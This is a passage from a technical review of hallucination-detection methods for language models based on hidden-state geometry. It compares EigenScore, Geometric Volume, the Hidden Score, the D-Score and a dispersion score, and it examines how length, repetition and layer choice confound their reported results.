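Three published examples illustrate the difficulty. When asked for the top five wine-producing states, LLaMA-7B answered "California" every time without clipping, but its answers varied among California, Washington, New York and Michigan with it. When asked who the player is in *Assassin's Creed 4*, the model always named Edward Kenway without clipping, and named other characters as well with it. EigenScore rose above the cut-off in both cases, and Chen and colleagues count these as successful detections because the reference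 answers are "Washington" and "third-person perspective". But California is the largest wine producer in the United States, and Edward Kenway is the game's main character. In the third example, the model clearly erred by crediting Freddie Mercury with the vocals on "The Great Gig in the Sky". Clipping changed one answer in ten to the right name, Claire Torry, and the score stayed well below the cut-off. Clipping can evidently change sound answers as well as false ones, so it improves detection only to the extent that it changes false ones more easily.

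### From questions to single answers

EigenScore gives one score to a whole batch of answers, so it rates the question and doesn't show which answer to trust. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B who said "have you no sense of decency", the main answer was correct, Joseph Nye Welch, but the batch also included Joseph McCarthy and "joe stalin". The batch scored −1.85, below the cut-off, so a user who received the answer "joe stalin" would have had no warning.

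In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2025) score both the question and the individual answers. They sample twenty answers at temperature 1 and, like Ricco and colleagues, convert each into a vector with a sentence encoder. This again gives indirect evidence about hidden states, but the method also works on commercial models such as GPT-4o mini.

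After scaling the vectors to length one, they reduce them to 15 dimensions and look for 16 *archetypes*. An archetype is a weighted average of the answers, and the procedure chooses the set so that weighted averages of the archetypes reproduce all the answers as closely as possible. This tends to place the archetypes near the outer edge of the cloud. The score for the question, *Geometric Volume*, is the logarithm of the volume of the shape with the archetypes as its corners, divided by its number of dimensions. With $m+1$ archetypes, the volume is

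$$V=\frac{1}{m!}\sqrt{\det(E^{\top}E)},$$

where the columns of $E$ are the edges that run from the first archetype to each of the others. Because the formula uses differences between archetypes, an offset that all the answers share has no effect, unlike in EigenScore.

Phillips and colleagues justify using volume by proving that the differential entropy $H$ of any distribution confined to a region of volume $V$ is at most $\log V$. The gap $\log V-H$ equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, of the distribution from a uniform one over the same region. This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the answers fill the region evenly. A tight cluster with a few distant outliers can therefore have a large volume and a low entropy. The volume depends on where the outermost answers lie, not on how many lie there, so like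 EigenScore it is a poor guide to whether a split is nine-to-one or even.

They also prove that their volume gives a tighter bound than a slanted box with the same edges, which is $m!$ times larger. Their main geometric competitor, Semantic Volume, measures a box of this kind with a log-determinant over text vectors. For 16 archetypes the factor is about 1.3 trillion, but it is the same for every question, so it can't change how the questions rank. Any improvement in AUROC must come from the choice of archetypes, and even that choice seems to matter little. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.753 with both 4 and 16 archetypes. Keeping enough dimensions mattered more, since AUROC dropped to 0.692 with only two dimensions.

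Phillips and colleagues tested hallucination detection with four models and four question sets. Geometric Volume had the highest AUROC in 8 of the 16 combinations. The evidence for the abstract's claim of superior results on medical questions is mixed. On K-QA, a set of 201 questions from real patients, Geometric Volume scored highest for three of the four models, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.73. On the larger MedicalQA set, it scored highest only for GPT-4o mini, with an AUROC of 0.61. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same set, its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy and 0.76 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

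The score for single answers, *Geometric Suspicion*, combines three signs that an answer is unusual within its batch:

- its average squared distance to its five nearest neighbours,
- its distance from the centre of the batch,
- its reliance on archetypes that the other answers rarely need.

For each sign, Phillips and colleagues count how many answers score at least as high as the one being scored, add one, and divide by $n+1$, where $n$ is the number of answers. The result, $p$, is small for unusual answers. They then sum $-2\log p$ over the three signs. In a batch of twenty without ties, the total ranges from 0 for the most typical answer to about 14 for an answer that is the most extreme on all three signs.

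They used this score to replace the model's default answer with the least suspicious one in the batch, on questions where the batch contained both correct and incorrect answers. The share of hallucinated answers fell by 15 to 31 percentage points on K-QA, depending on the model, and by 5 to 9 points on MedicalQA. On TriviaQA, the change ranged from a 7-point fall to a half-point rise, which occurred with Qwen3-8B. A simpler score that rates each answer by its similarity to the others did almost as well in most of the sixteen cases, and better in four.

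The method assumes that the majority is right. In about half of the cases where the default answer was a hallucination, all twenty samples were hallucinations too, so the method had no better answer to choose. Phillips and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing correct and incorrect answers within mixed batches. When at most half of the answers were wrong, the wrong ones were more isolated and further from the centre, as expected, but when more than three-quarters were wrong, the correct answers were the outliers.

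## Spread across the tokens of a single answer

Sampling ten or twenty answers multiplies the computation needed for a reply, and it can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. An approach that needs less computation runs a model once over a single finished answer and measures how far apart the hidden states of the answer's tokens lie. Because it measures spread within each answer, it could in principle catch self-consistent errors. It also scores answers individually, whereas EigenScore gives one score to a whole batch.

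With Llama-2-7B, the single-pass method in *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) took 2.7 seconds per passage to score all 32 layers, while EigenScore took 98 seconds.

### Hidden Score: volume per token

Sriramanan and colleagues observe that a model often answers the same question correctly in some samples and wrongly in others. A model that gives a false answer may therefore also have learned the true one, and its hidden states may differ between true and false text.

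To measure this, they join the prompt and the response into one text of $m$ tokens, run the model over it and take the hidden states at one layer as the columns of a matrix $H$. The *Hidden Score* is the log-determinant per token that Yeats and colleagues later tested:

$$\mathrm{HS}=\frac{1}{m}\log\det(H^{\top}H)=\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\sigma_i ,$$

where $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $H$. The detector flags the response if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

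This score measures volume per token. Each token multiplies the volume by $r_t$, the distance from its hidden state to the space spanned by the earlier tokens' hidden states, so the score is twice the average of $\log r_t$. For three tokens, distances of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give a volume of 0.05 and a score of $2\log(0.05)/3$, or about −2.0.

The score also includes the prompt's tokens. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so the prompt contributes the same distances whatever answer follows. Two equally long answers to the same question therefore differ in score only because of their own tokens, but scores for answers to different questions also depend on how the questions are worded.

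The detector assumes that a larger volume, which Yeats and colleagues describe as a more diffuse representation, means hallucination. The argument from mixed samples gives a reason to expect true and false text to differ, but no reason to expect false text to have the larger volume. Ding and colleagues, by contrast, expect hallucinated answers to be more tightly clustered.

### D-Score: counting directions

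Raimondi and colleagues (July 2026) replace the volume with the count introduced earlier. For a fixed model, layer and tolerance $\tau>1$, they define the D-Score $D_\tau(x)$ of a text $x$ as the number of singular values with $\sigma_1/\sigma_i\le\tau$ (Definition 1). The detector predicts a hallucination when $D_\tau(x)>\bar D$, where $\bar D$ is a whole-number cut-off chosen on separate data.

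Suppose the singular values are 100, 40, 15, 12 and 3, and $\tau=10$. The floor is $100/10=10$. Four values exceed it, so the D-Score is 4. A cut-off of 3 would flag the text.

The D-Score excludes singular values below the floor, whereas the Hidden Score depends heavily on the smallest ones. The count also takes less computation because an algorithm can find the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix from the largest down and stop at the first one below $\lambda_1/\tau^2$.

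### The argument for conflict directions

The conflict argument applies only when the model has information against a false claim. To define these errors, which the D-Score is meant to catch, Raimondi and colleagues imagine an ideal probe that reads everything inside the model and outputs a well-calibrated probability that a claim is supported. Nobody can build such a probe. A text is an *internal hallucination* if it contains at least one unsupported claim to which the probe gives a probability of at most $\beta$, a tolerance below one half. They hypothesize that the probability of an internal hallucination never falls as the D-Score rises.

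Proposition 1 gives a mechanism that could make this true. It writes the matrix of hidden states as a sum, $S+C$. The coherent component $S$ represents the asserted content, including its entities, relations and grammar. The conflict component $C$ represents counter-evidence, doubt or missing support. The proposition makes two assumptions:

- **Orthogonality.** The singular directions of $C$ are at right angles to those of $S$.
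- **Strength.** At least $q$ singular values of $C$ are no smaller than $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$, and none exceeds $\sigma_1(S)$.

It concludes that $D_\tau(S+C)\ge D_\tau(S)+q$. The proof is short:

1. Because the directions are at right angles, a rotation of the axes puts $S$ and $C$ into separate blocks of the matrix. The singular values of $S+C$ are then simply those of $S$ and those of $C$ in one list.
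2. No singular value of $C$ exceeds $\sigma_1(S)$, so the largest value in the list is still $\sigma_1(S)$ and the floor stays at $\sigma_1(S)/\tau$.
3. Every value of $S$ that cleared the floor still does, and at least $q$ values of $C$ now clear it as well.

With $\tau=10$, if $S$ has singular values of 100, 40 and 15 and $C$ has 20 and 12, the count rises from 3 to 5.

Orthogonality is the least secure assumption because step 1 needs it twice. Each singular value comes with a direction in the space of hidden states and a pattern across tokens, which gives the direction's weight at each token. The directions must be orthogonal to one another, and so must the patterns. The idea that doubt occupies otherwise unused directions supports only the requirement on directions, and doesn't explain why doubt should also follow an unrelated pattern across tokens.

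A two-token text shows the difference. Suppose the content puts both hidden states at (3, 0), the conflict affects only the second coordinate, and $\tau=3$.

| Conflict at each token | Hidden states | Singular values | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 4.24 and 0 | 1 |
| +2 and −2 | (3, 2) and (3, −2) | 4.24 and 2.83 | 2 |
| +2 and +2 | (3, 2) and (3, 2) | 5.10 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 and +2 | (3, 0) and (3, 2) | 4.50 and 1.33 | 1 |

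Wherever there is conflict, it is strong enough for the proposition and perpendicular to the content in hidden-state space. The count rises only when the conflict's pattern across tokens is also perpendicular to the content's, as it is with +2 and −2. If every token carries the same doubt, the states all shift together and no new direction appears. If only the false word carries the doubt, which seems a natural case, a new direction appears but falls below the floor.

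A text of $T$ tokens can have at most $T$ mutually orthogonal patterns across its tokens. Different tokens in a 4,096-dimensional space will normally use all $T$ patterns, which leaves no orthogonal pattern for the conflict. Raimondi and colleagues call orthogonality idealised and say that the separation may hold only statistically.

The strength assumption is also difficult to meet because it compares the conflict with the largest singular value. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that massive activations at the first token are the main reason why token states collapse into a few dominant directions in the middle layers. In Llama 2, such an activation can reach about 2,600. With $\tau=10$, a conflict direction would need a singular value of a tenth of that, or 260. If an ordinary hidden state has 4,096 coordinates of around 0.3, its length is about 19, so reaching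 260 would take more than 180 ordinary tokens pointing exactly along the conflict direction.

A much larger $\tau$ would avoid this problem but change what the score measures. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that the first token's state barely varies between inputs in those layers, so $\sigma_1$ is nearly constant there and the D-Score counts the singular values above a nearly fixed value. The score would then rise with the length of the text and the size of the ordinary hidden states, although dividing by $\sigma_1$ was supposed to remove the effect of size.

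Even if both assumptions held, the proposition would compare a text with an imaginary version of the same text without the conflict. A detector has to compare different texts, and a true but complicated passage may use more directions than a simple false one, so only tests can show whether false texts score higher overall.

### Results on two benchmarks

Raimondi and colleagues tested the D-Score with Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B on two collections of text that people had checked for errors. FAVA-Annotation contains model responses to general questions and instructions, with errors such as wrong names, invented facts and unverifiable statements. They also used summaries of news articles from RAGTruth, where anything the article doesn't support is a hallucination. In both collections, a text counts as hallucinated if any part of it is.

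The table gives AUROCs. It includes the *Attention Score*, also from *LLM-Check*. This score averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself, so it does not measure the spread of hidden states.

| Model | FAVA: Hidden Score | FAVA: D-Score | FAVA: Attention Score | RAGTruth: Hidden Score | RAGTruth: D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.723 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
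| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.717 | 0.519 | 0.602 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.682 | 0.550 | 0.615 |

The D-Score beats the Hidden Score, the other measure of token spread, in all six comparisons, by 4 to 10 points on FAVA and by 3 to 8 on RAGTruth. On FAVA, however, the Attention Score, another single-pass detector, has a higher AUROC than the D-Score for all three models. Raimondi and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

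The samples are small. The FAVA test used 167 texts with hallucinations and 167 without, so an AUROC near 0.63 has a standard error of about 0.03. Chance could explain much of the 4-point lead for Llama-2-7B, but it is less likely to explain the 10-point lead for Llama-3-8B. On RAGTruth, the D-Score's lead depends on the metric. With the false-alarm rate held near 5%, the D-Score caught 12.9% of hallucinated summaries for Llama-3-8B, while the Hidden Score caught 15.8%. Every detector that *PARALLAX* tested on RAGTruth had an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.57.

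Some of the other baselines are unreliable. Three scores based on the model's token probabilities have the same AUROCs for Llama-2-7B as for Llama-3-8B: 0.532 for perplexity, 0.569 for window entropy and 0.538 for logit entropy. The two models have different weights and split text into tokens differently, so a copying error is far more likely than a coincidence. The repeated figures also appear in *LLM-Check*, so the error probably began there. The error doesn't affect the comparison between the D-Score and the Hidden Score, but it means that at least one of the two models has no reliable probability baseline.

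Both papers also report the best layer for each model. If 32 layers gave independent scores with no information, the best of them would have an average AUROC of about 0.565 on a test of this size. The real inflation is smaller, because neighbouring layers give similar scores. Sriramanan and colleagues found the Hidden Score very stable across layers. Raimondi and colleagues varied both the layer and $\tau$ for Llama-3-8B on FAVA, and many neighbouring settings gave similar results, so the D-Score's result there does not depend on one setting. They did not repeat the check on other models or on RAGTruth.

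All three models in these tests read the same supplied FAVA passages, and at most one of them can have written any given passage, so the results mostly concern errors in text the model did not write. Sriramanan and colleagues tested a model's own text and other models' text separately on RAGTruth, with Llama-2-7B as the reader. The Hidden Score had an AUROC of 0.541 on Llama-2-7B's own summaries, compared with 0.597 on Llama-2-13B's and 0.593 on Llama-2-70B's. It reached 0.619 on GPT-4's summaries, though the published percentages imply there were only 54 of these, and fell to 0.537 on Mistral-7B's. A model's own mistakes may be harder to detect because it assigned them a high probability.

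### Errors the model can recognise

If the conflict argument is right, the D-Score should work better on errors that contradict information the model has. To test this, Raimondi and colleagues showed each model the FAVA prompts and responses and asked, at temperature zero, whether each response was a hallucination. They then removed the hallucinated responses that the model had failed to flag and recomputed the AUROC.

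| Model | D-Score, all texts | D-Score, recognised errors only | Hidden Score, all texts | Hidden Score, recognised errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.639 | 0.655 | 0.582 | 0.596 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.670 | 0.725 | 0.571 | 0.622 |

The D-Score improved markedly only for Llama-3-8B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that many of the detector's mistakes on the full set come from errors the model cannot identify. The result for Llama-2-7B doesn't necessarily contradict that conclusion. The sizes of its subsets imply that it flagged about 89 of the 167 hallucinated texts and about 86 of the 167 others. Its stated judgements were therefore little better than chance, and removing texts based on them should not change the D-Score's performance.

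The rise for Llama-3-8B is still weak evidence for extra conflict directions. The Hidden Score rose almost as much, 5.1 points against 5.5, so the recognised errors may be more blatant and therefore easier for any detector to catch. The sample is also small, at 118 texts, and hard to interpret, because the filter as described should have kept all 167 texts without hallucinations.

The conflict argument fits the results by type of error less well. It suggests that wrong names should be easy to detect, since the model may have stored the right one, and that invented things should be hard to detect, since the model has no facts about them. Sriramanan and colleagues found the opposite with the Hidden Score, whose AUROC was 0.805 for invented content and 0.679 for wrong names and other entities. The D-Score might behave differently because it is a count, and the Hidden Score is a volume, which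 can change when a count does not. Raimondi and colleagues do not break down their D-Score results by type of error.

### When the score fails

Raimondi and colleagues list three reasons the D-Score may miss a hallucination. The model may not represent the evidence against the claim, the conflict may leave a trace too weak to exceed the floor, or the conflict may change the length of the hidden states instead of adding directions. The score can also raise false alarms, because a long, varied or complex text may use many directions without containing an error. The researchers present the D-Score as a measure of risk that needs calibration, not as a test of truth.

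Length is the most practical of these concerns, since the count can rise with the number of tokens. Raimondi and colleagues say the score may partly reflect differences in length and complexity between texts, and leave tests on texts of similar length to future work. Without those tests, it remains possible that hallucinated responses score higher partly because they are longer, since a longer response has more chances to contain an error.

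Single-pass scores have also done poorly on long texts. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested several detectors on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The questions were about internet protocol standards, and the reasoning averaged between 1,000 and 1,400 tokens. A spectral score from *LLM-Check*, apparently the Hidden Score, had an AUROC of 0.50. It caught 92% of the hallucinations but also flagged many sound answers. Lu and colleagues say such methods do poorly because they are sensitive to prompt length and miss contradictions between sentences. Semantic entropy reached 0.85 on the same material, but took up to two hours for an input of about 1,000 tokens.

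## Why token spread points in opposite directions in different studies

The Hidden Score and the D-Score both treat widely spread tokens as a sign of hallucination. Ding and colleagues do the opposite and flag answers whose tokens lie close together. Test results support both rules, so spread probably depends on properties of the text that accompany errors in some tests and correct answers in others. The most likely properties are length, repetition and subject matter.

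### Tight clusters as the warning sign

Ding and colleagues define their dispersion score as $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}D_\ell$, where $D_\ell$ is the mean distance of the answer's tokens from their centre at layer $\ell$ and $L$ is the number of layers. The score excludes prompt tokens. Because the distances are not normalized, layers whose hidden states have larger norms count for more.

Ding and colleagues expect a hallucinated answer to have overly uniform hidden states, which they call semantic collapse. They reason that as a model writes a faithful answer token by token, each token should add information, which makes the hidden states varied. But the amount of information in an answer doesn't determine whether it is true. An invented biography with precise dates and places adds information at every step, while a correct solution to a sum may restate the question several times.

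On GSM8K, a set of 1,318 school-level word problems, low dispersion detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74 when Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its working and always chose the most likely token. Treating high dispersion as the warning sign, as the Hidden Score does, would give 0.26 on the same data. The paper's main GSM8K comparison with other detectors leaves out this model, so it is unclear how close a simpler score could come to 0.74.

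A further test evaluated dispersion separately from the drift score, the other half of the method. The figures match the paper's results on Belebele, a reading comprehension test. Dispersion alone had an AUROC of 0.58 for Qwen1.5-7B, 0.64 for Llama-2-7B, 0.77 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.96 for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The direction is the same for all four models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 0.96 is only slightly better than the AUROC of 0.92 that the average probability of the model's top choice achieved for the same model.

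Ding and colleagues illustrate the pattern with layer 10 plots of eight GSM8K answers, which they also print. The four hallucinated answers have roughly 150 to 210 words each, while three of the four faithful ones have about 100 or fewer. Repetition alone doesn't mark an error. One hallucinated answer, about the profit from renovating a house, uses the phrase "value of the house after repairs" five times, but the longest faithful answer repeats a phrase about discounted glasses seven times. Eight examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that wrong answers in this test may differ from right ones in length and style.

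### Five defects, built to order

Yeats and colleagues avoided such differences by writing the hallucinations themselves, one defect at a time. They started with 550 questions, each with one correct number as its answer. Of these, 400 asked for the product of two numbers between 40 and 59, 70 asked for the year of a historical event, and 80 asked how often a word appears in a list. Every correct response repeats the question, then gives the number, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438."

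They then introduced five defects, each at three levels of severity:

- **Incorrectness** changes the number. At the top level, it is off by 100 to 999 in arithmetic, by 21 to 50 years in history and by 3 in counting.
- **Under-confidence** inserts "probably", "maybe" or, at the top level, "not".
- **Irrelevance** replaces the question in the prompt, so that the response answers a question nobody asked. At the top level, the new question comes from another subject.
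- **Incoherence** states the answer two, three or four times, with a wrong number each time until the last, which is correct.
- **Incompleteness** ends the response after 90%, 80% or 70% of its length and adds an end-of-text token.

The top level of under-confidence is misnamed, since "is not 2438" denies the right answer instead of doubting it.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed every prompt and response under teacher forcing. The table shows the AUROC at the highest severity level and the best of 32 layers, with the Hidden Score listed first and matrix entropy second. The pooled set has 75 arithmetic, 70 history and 80 counting questions.

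| Defect | Arithmetic | History | Counting | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.69, 0.56 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.57, 0.56 |
| Under-confidence | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.56, 0.63 | 0.69, 0.59 |
| Irrelevance | 0.89, 0.99 | 0.98, 0.76 | 0.99, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.81 |
| Incoherence | 0.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.99 | 0.03, 1.00 |
| Incompleteness | 0.99, 0.00 | 0.97, 0.33 | 0.86, 0.50 | 0.83, 0.39 |

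Both scores are higher when the product is wrong. This agrees with the Hidden Score's usual rule but contradicts that of Ding and colleagues, even though both tests involve arithmetic and the same model family. Larger errors are easier to detect, with the Hidden Score's AUROC in arithmetic rising from 0.88 for errors below 10 to 0.92 for errors of 100 or more. In counting, neither score does much better than guessing.

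In every subject, incoherent responses almost always have lower Hidden Scores than sound ones, so a detector that flags high scores would miss nearly all of them.

### What the formulas predict

Length and repetition could explain these reversals, as the first section suggested, but this is an inference from the formulas that nobody has tested directly. Suppose a text has ten tokens whose hidden states have length one and are at right angles to each other, and that when a token recurs, its new state has a cosine of 0.99 with the old one. The table compares this text with two longer ones, one that contains the same ten tokens twice and one that has twenty tokens, nine of which are the same word.

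| Measure | Ten different tokens | The same ten, twice | Twenty tokens, one word nine times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance to centre | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Hidden Score | 0.00 | −1.96 | −1.73 |
| Matrix entropy | 2.30 | 2.33 | 2.04 |
| D-Score, τ = 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |

Repeating all the content sharply lowers the Hidden Score but barely changes the entropy. If the copies were exact, every non-zero eigenvalue would double, their shares of the total would stay the same, and the entropy would not change. Small differences between the copies add new directions with small eigenvalues, which raise the entropy slightly. The changing numbers in the incoherent responses would raise it further, and the longer text also increases the maximum possible entropy. Even a small rise can produce an AUROC of 1.00 if it is consistent.

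*Layer by Layer* supports this distinction between repetition and length. In Pythia-410M, a small model, replacing more of a prompt with repeated tokens lowered matrix entropy in the middle layers, while lengthening the prompt raised it. Incoherent responses are both more repetitive and longer, and the effect of length evidently outweighs that of repetition.

The same account applies to incomplete responses, but the effect reverses because they have fewer tokens and fewer words copied from the prompt. It also explains why entropy scores 0.00 on incomplete arithmetic but 0.50 on incomplete counting. Arithmetic texts are all about the same length, so every shortened text is shorter than every complete one. Counting questions list a word between 3 and 12 times, so a shortened text can easily be longer than a complete one.

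The Hidden Score may detect irrelevant responses by how little wording they share with the prompt. In arithmetic and in the pooled set, it detected them best at the first layer, where a hidden state still depends largely on the token itself. A relevant response copies its question from the prompt, so much of the text appears twice. An irrelevant one repeats less, so fewer of its hidden states are near-copies and they span a larger volume. If this is right, the 0.94 is little evidence that the model has recognised that the response misses the point.

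The Attention Score also reversed on incoherence, with a pooled AUROC of 0.08, even though it depends on each token's attention to itself and not on spread. A token's attention weights sum to one, so its own share tends to shrink as more text comes before it. Text length is therefore a more plausible common cause of the reversals than anything about contradictions.

### Pooling the subjects, and a correction

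The Hidden Score's AUROC on wrong numbers drops from 0.92 in arithmetic to 0.57 in the pooled set, partly because the score never worked well for counting. A subject's typical score also depends on its wording, and Yeats and colleagues found that scores differ more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

A rough calculation reproduces the drop. If the three subjects' scores did not overlap, a wrong answer would outrank every correct answer from a lower-scoring subject and none from a higher-scoring one. Comparisons between subjects would then average 0.5, and they make up about two-thirds of all comparisons in the pooled set. Combining them with each subject's own result (0.92, 0.69 and 0.53) predicts a pooled AUROC of 0.57 for the Hidden Score, and the same method predicts 0.56 for matrix entropy. Both match the published figures, although the best layer varies between subjects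 and the agreement may be partly luck.

Yeats and colleagues correct for this with *perturbation normalisation*, which compares a response with altered copies of itself. For a score $f$ and a response with hidden states $H$, it computes

$$f^*(H)=\frac{f(H)-\mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the score over the copies. They make six copies by adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the stated answer. Suppose a response scores 1.0 and its copies score 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.5. The mean is 1.35, the standard deviation is 0.096, and the normalised score is −3.7. If the subject raised all seven scores by 2, the result would be the same. A correct answer should score below its altered copies, and a wrong one should not stand out from them in this way.

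On the smallest errors in the pooled set, normalisation raised the AUROC at layer 30 from 0.56 to 0.96 for the Hidden Score and from 0.55 to 0.96 for matrix entropy. Removing differences between subjects could account for only part of this gain, because the Hidden Score's results for the separate subjects at this error level were 0.88, 0.66 and 0.51, an average of about 0.68. The rest must come from removing differences between individual questions within a subject.

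The method requires knowing in advance which tokens contain the answer and having plausible alternatives in the same format. Yeats and colleagues suggest that another language model could locate the answer. Alternatives are easy to produce for a year or a product but much harder for a summary with dozens of claims. The model also has to process seven texts instead of one.

The normalised score is also narrower, because it measures only whether the hidden states favour this number over its neighbours. The model's probabilities for the seven numbers might show the same preference, but Yeats and colleagues did not compare them with the score. If a model has firmly learned a wrong date, its hidden states would presumably favour that date.

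### Comparing the possible causes

The studies behind the three scores differ in almost every respect.

| | Dispersion score | Hidden Score | D-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of hallucination | Low | High | High |
| Tokens in the cloud | Answer only | Prompt and answer | Whole input text |
| Formula | Raw distance | Raw volume | Count relative to the largest |
| Layers | Average of all | Best one | Best one |
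| Text | The model's own | Mostly supplied | Mostly supplied |
| Tasks | Problems with written working, exam and reading questions | General questions, summaries | General questions, summaries |

Distance and volume depend on the length of the hidden states, while matrix entropy and the D-Score ignore their overall scale, so two measures can disagree about which of two texts has more spread. For example, two vectors of length 3 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 1.90 apart and have a matrix entropy of 0.33, while two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 are 1.00 apart and have an entropy of 0.56. If wrong answers tended to have shorter hidden states pointing in more varied directions, they would look clustered by distance and scattered by entropy. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Hidden Score also depends on their length and still points in the same direction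 as the D-Score.

A long, repetitive text could satisfy both rules, as the third column of the worked example shows. The longer text with a recurring word has a lower mean distance and a higher D-Score than the text of ten different tokens. Ding and colleagues would therefore classify a long, repetitive wrong answer as a hallucination because its tokens are clustered, and Raimondi and colleagues would do so because it uses more directions.

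Longer answers tend to contain more errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sorted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model's responses in RAGTruth by length. The share with hallucinations rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. If the share rises evenly across the fifths, token count alone would have an AUROC of about 0.74, well above the D-Score's 0.57 to 0.62 on RAGTruth summaries. The comparison is loose because RAGTruth also contains other tasks, which may differ from summaries in length and error rate.

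*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares an effective-rank score computed from hidden states with answer length on three sets of short factual questions. The score's correlation with answer length was 0.76 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.80 for Mistral-7B. When the prompt included five worked examples, the score performed only slightly better than a simple count of the answer's length. Its average AUROC was 0.678 compared with 0.671 for Llama, and 0.697 compared with 0.693 for Mistral.

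How researchers grade answers can strengthen this effect. Many use ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer and gives low marks to long answers even when they are correct. A score that tracks length will then appear to detect errors. In a test without worked examples, using Mistral on Natural Questions, effective rank had an AUROC of 0.925 under ROUGE but 0.678 when GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

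Length explains the Hidden Score less well. *The Illusion of Progress* found only weak correlations between its log-determinant and answer length, −0.19 for Llama and 0.31 for Mistral. Some of the score's variation probably comes from vocabulary. *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models* (2026), which trains a classifier on the spread of hidden states, reports that the classifier typically erred when rare names or technical terms raised dispersion in correct answers, or when a single wrong name in an otherwise fluent answer left dispersion low. Averaging over 150 tokens dilutes an error that affects only one of them.

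The Hidden Score rises on wrong products in the template, while dispersion falls on wrong GSM8K answers, so arithmetic alone does not determine the direction. Right and wrong responses in the template differ only in the final number, but a mistake in a GSM8K answer can change everything after it, including the answer's length and how often it restates the problem. The template test may therefore be measuring the effect of a false number, and the GSM8K test a style of failed reasoning.

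*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* reports that the first token's hidden state in Llama-3-8B is usually about 100 times as long as the others. If the text has 50 other tokens, with states at right angles to the first and to each other, the matrix entropy is 0.05, out of a maximum of 3.93. With 100 other tokens it is 0.10, so at layers where the first state is this long, entropy rises almost in proportion to the number of tokens. When the researchers removed the computation that creates the long state, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 on their normalised scale instead of dropping to 0.02.

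Entropy therefore measures different things at different depths. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) found that entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts high, drops sharply after the first layer and then rises to a peak around layer 27. The dispersion score avoids the opening token by leaving out the prompt, but the other scores usually include that token.

Reporting the best layer can also hide a disagreement. If spread rises with errors at some layers and falls at others, a researcher who expects a rise will pick a layer where it rises. Ding and colleagues average over all layers, so their result cannot come from choosing a layer this way.

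**Own or supplied text.** Errors in supplied responses may differ in kind from a model's real hallucinations, though Yeats and colleagues treat them as a reasonable substitute. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) trained probes on a model's own errors and on errors the researchers had inserted. On one of its three tasks, a probe trained on the model's own errors had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.75 on other errors of that kind and 0.17 on inserted ones. On the other two tasks, probes trained on the model's own errors did well on inserted ones. The paper found no strong evidence that the ability to detect inserted errors carries over to other kinds.

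Supplied text can still contain a usable signal. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses trained probes on the hidden states of a model that only reads other models' summaries, and detects errors in those summaries with scores of 0.770 to 0.838. It does not compare these with probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. *The Illusion of Progress* provides the closest evidence for label-free spread. Its log-determinant test on Llama-3.1-8B's own answers had an average AUROC of 0.52. The signal therefore disappeared, rather than reversing, when the model wrote the text itself, though the questions also differed from those in the other tests.

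Length and repetition have the most supporting evidence and can explain why the dispersion score and the D-Score disagree. The choice of layers and the treatment of the prompt could plausibly reverse a result too. There is too little evidence to judge whether it matters if the model wrote the text itself or was given it.

### An experiment to separate them

Researchers would have two models, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer the same questions from GSM8K, TriviaQA and the RAGTruth summaries several times at a temperature of 1. Wherever a model gives both right and wrong answers to a question, they would pair one of each, which removes differences in subject matter. They would build one set of random pairs and another in which the two answers have nearly the same length and the same share of repeated phrases.

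The researchers would then run every answer through both models, so that each text is one model's own output and supplied text for the other. They would make a third collection by changing a single number or name in correct answers, as in the template test. For each text, they would compute mean distance, the Hidden Score, matrix entropy and the D-Score at every layer, with and without the prompt, and with and without scaling each hidden state to length one.

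The result for each combination is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher spread. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 0.016, which is small enough to distinguish a share of 0.55 from 0.50. Each possible cause would produce a different pattern of shares across the combinations.

| Cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Length or repetition | The measures disagree on random pairs but not on matched ones |
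| Absolute or relative measure | Scaling to length one removes the disagreement |
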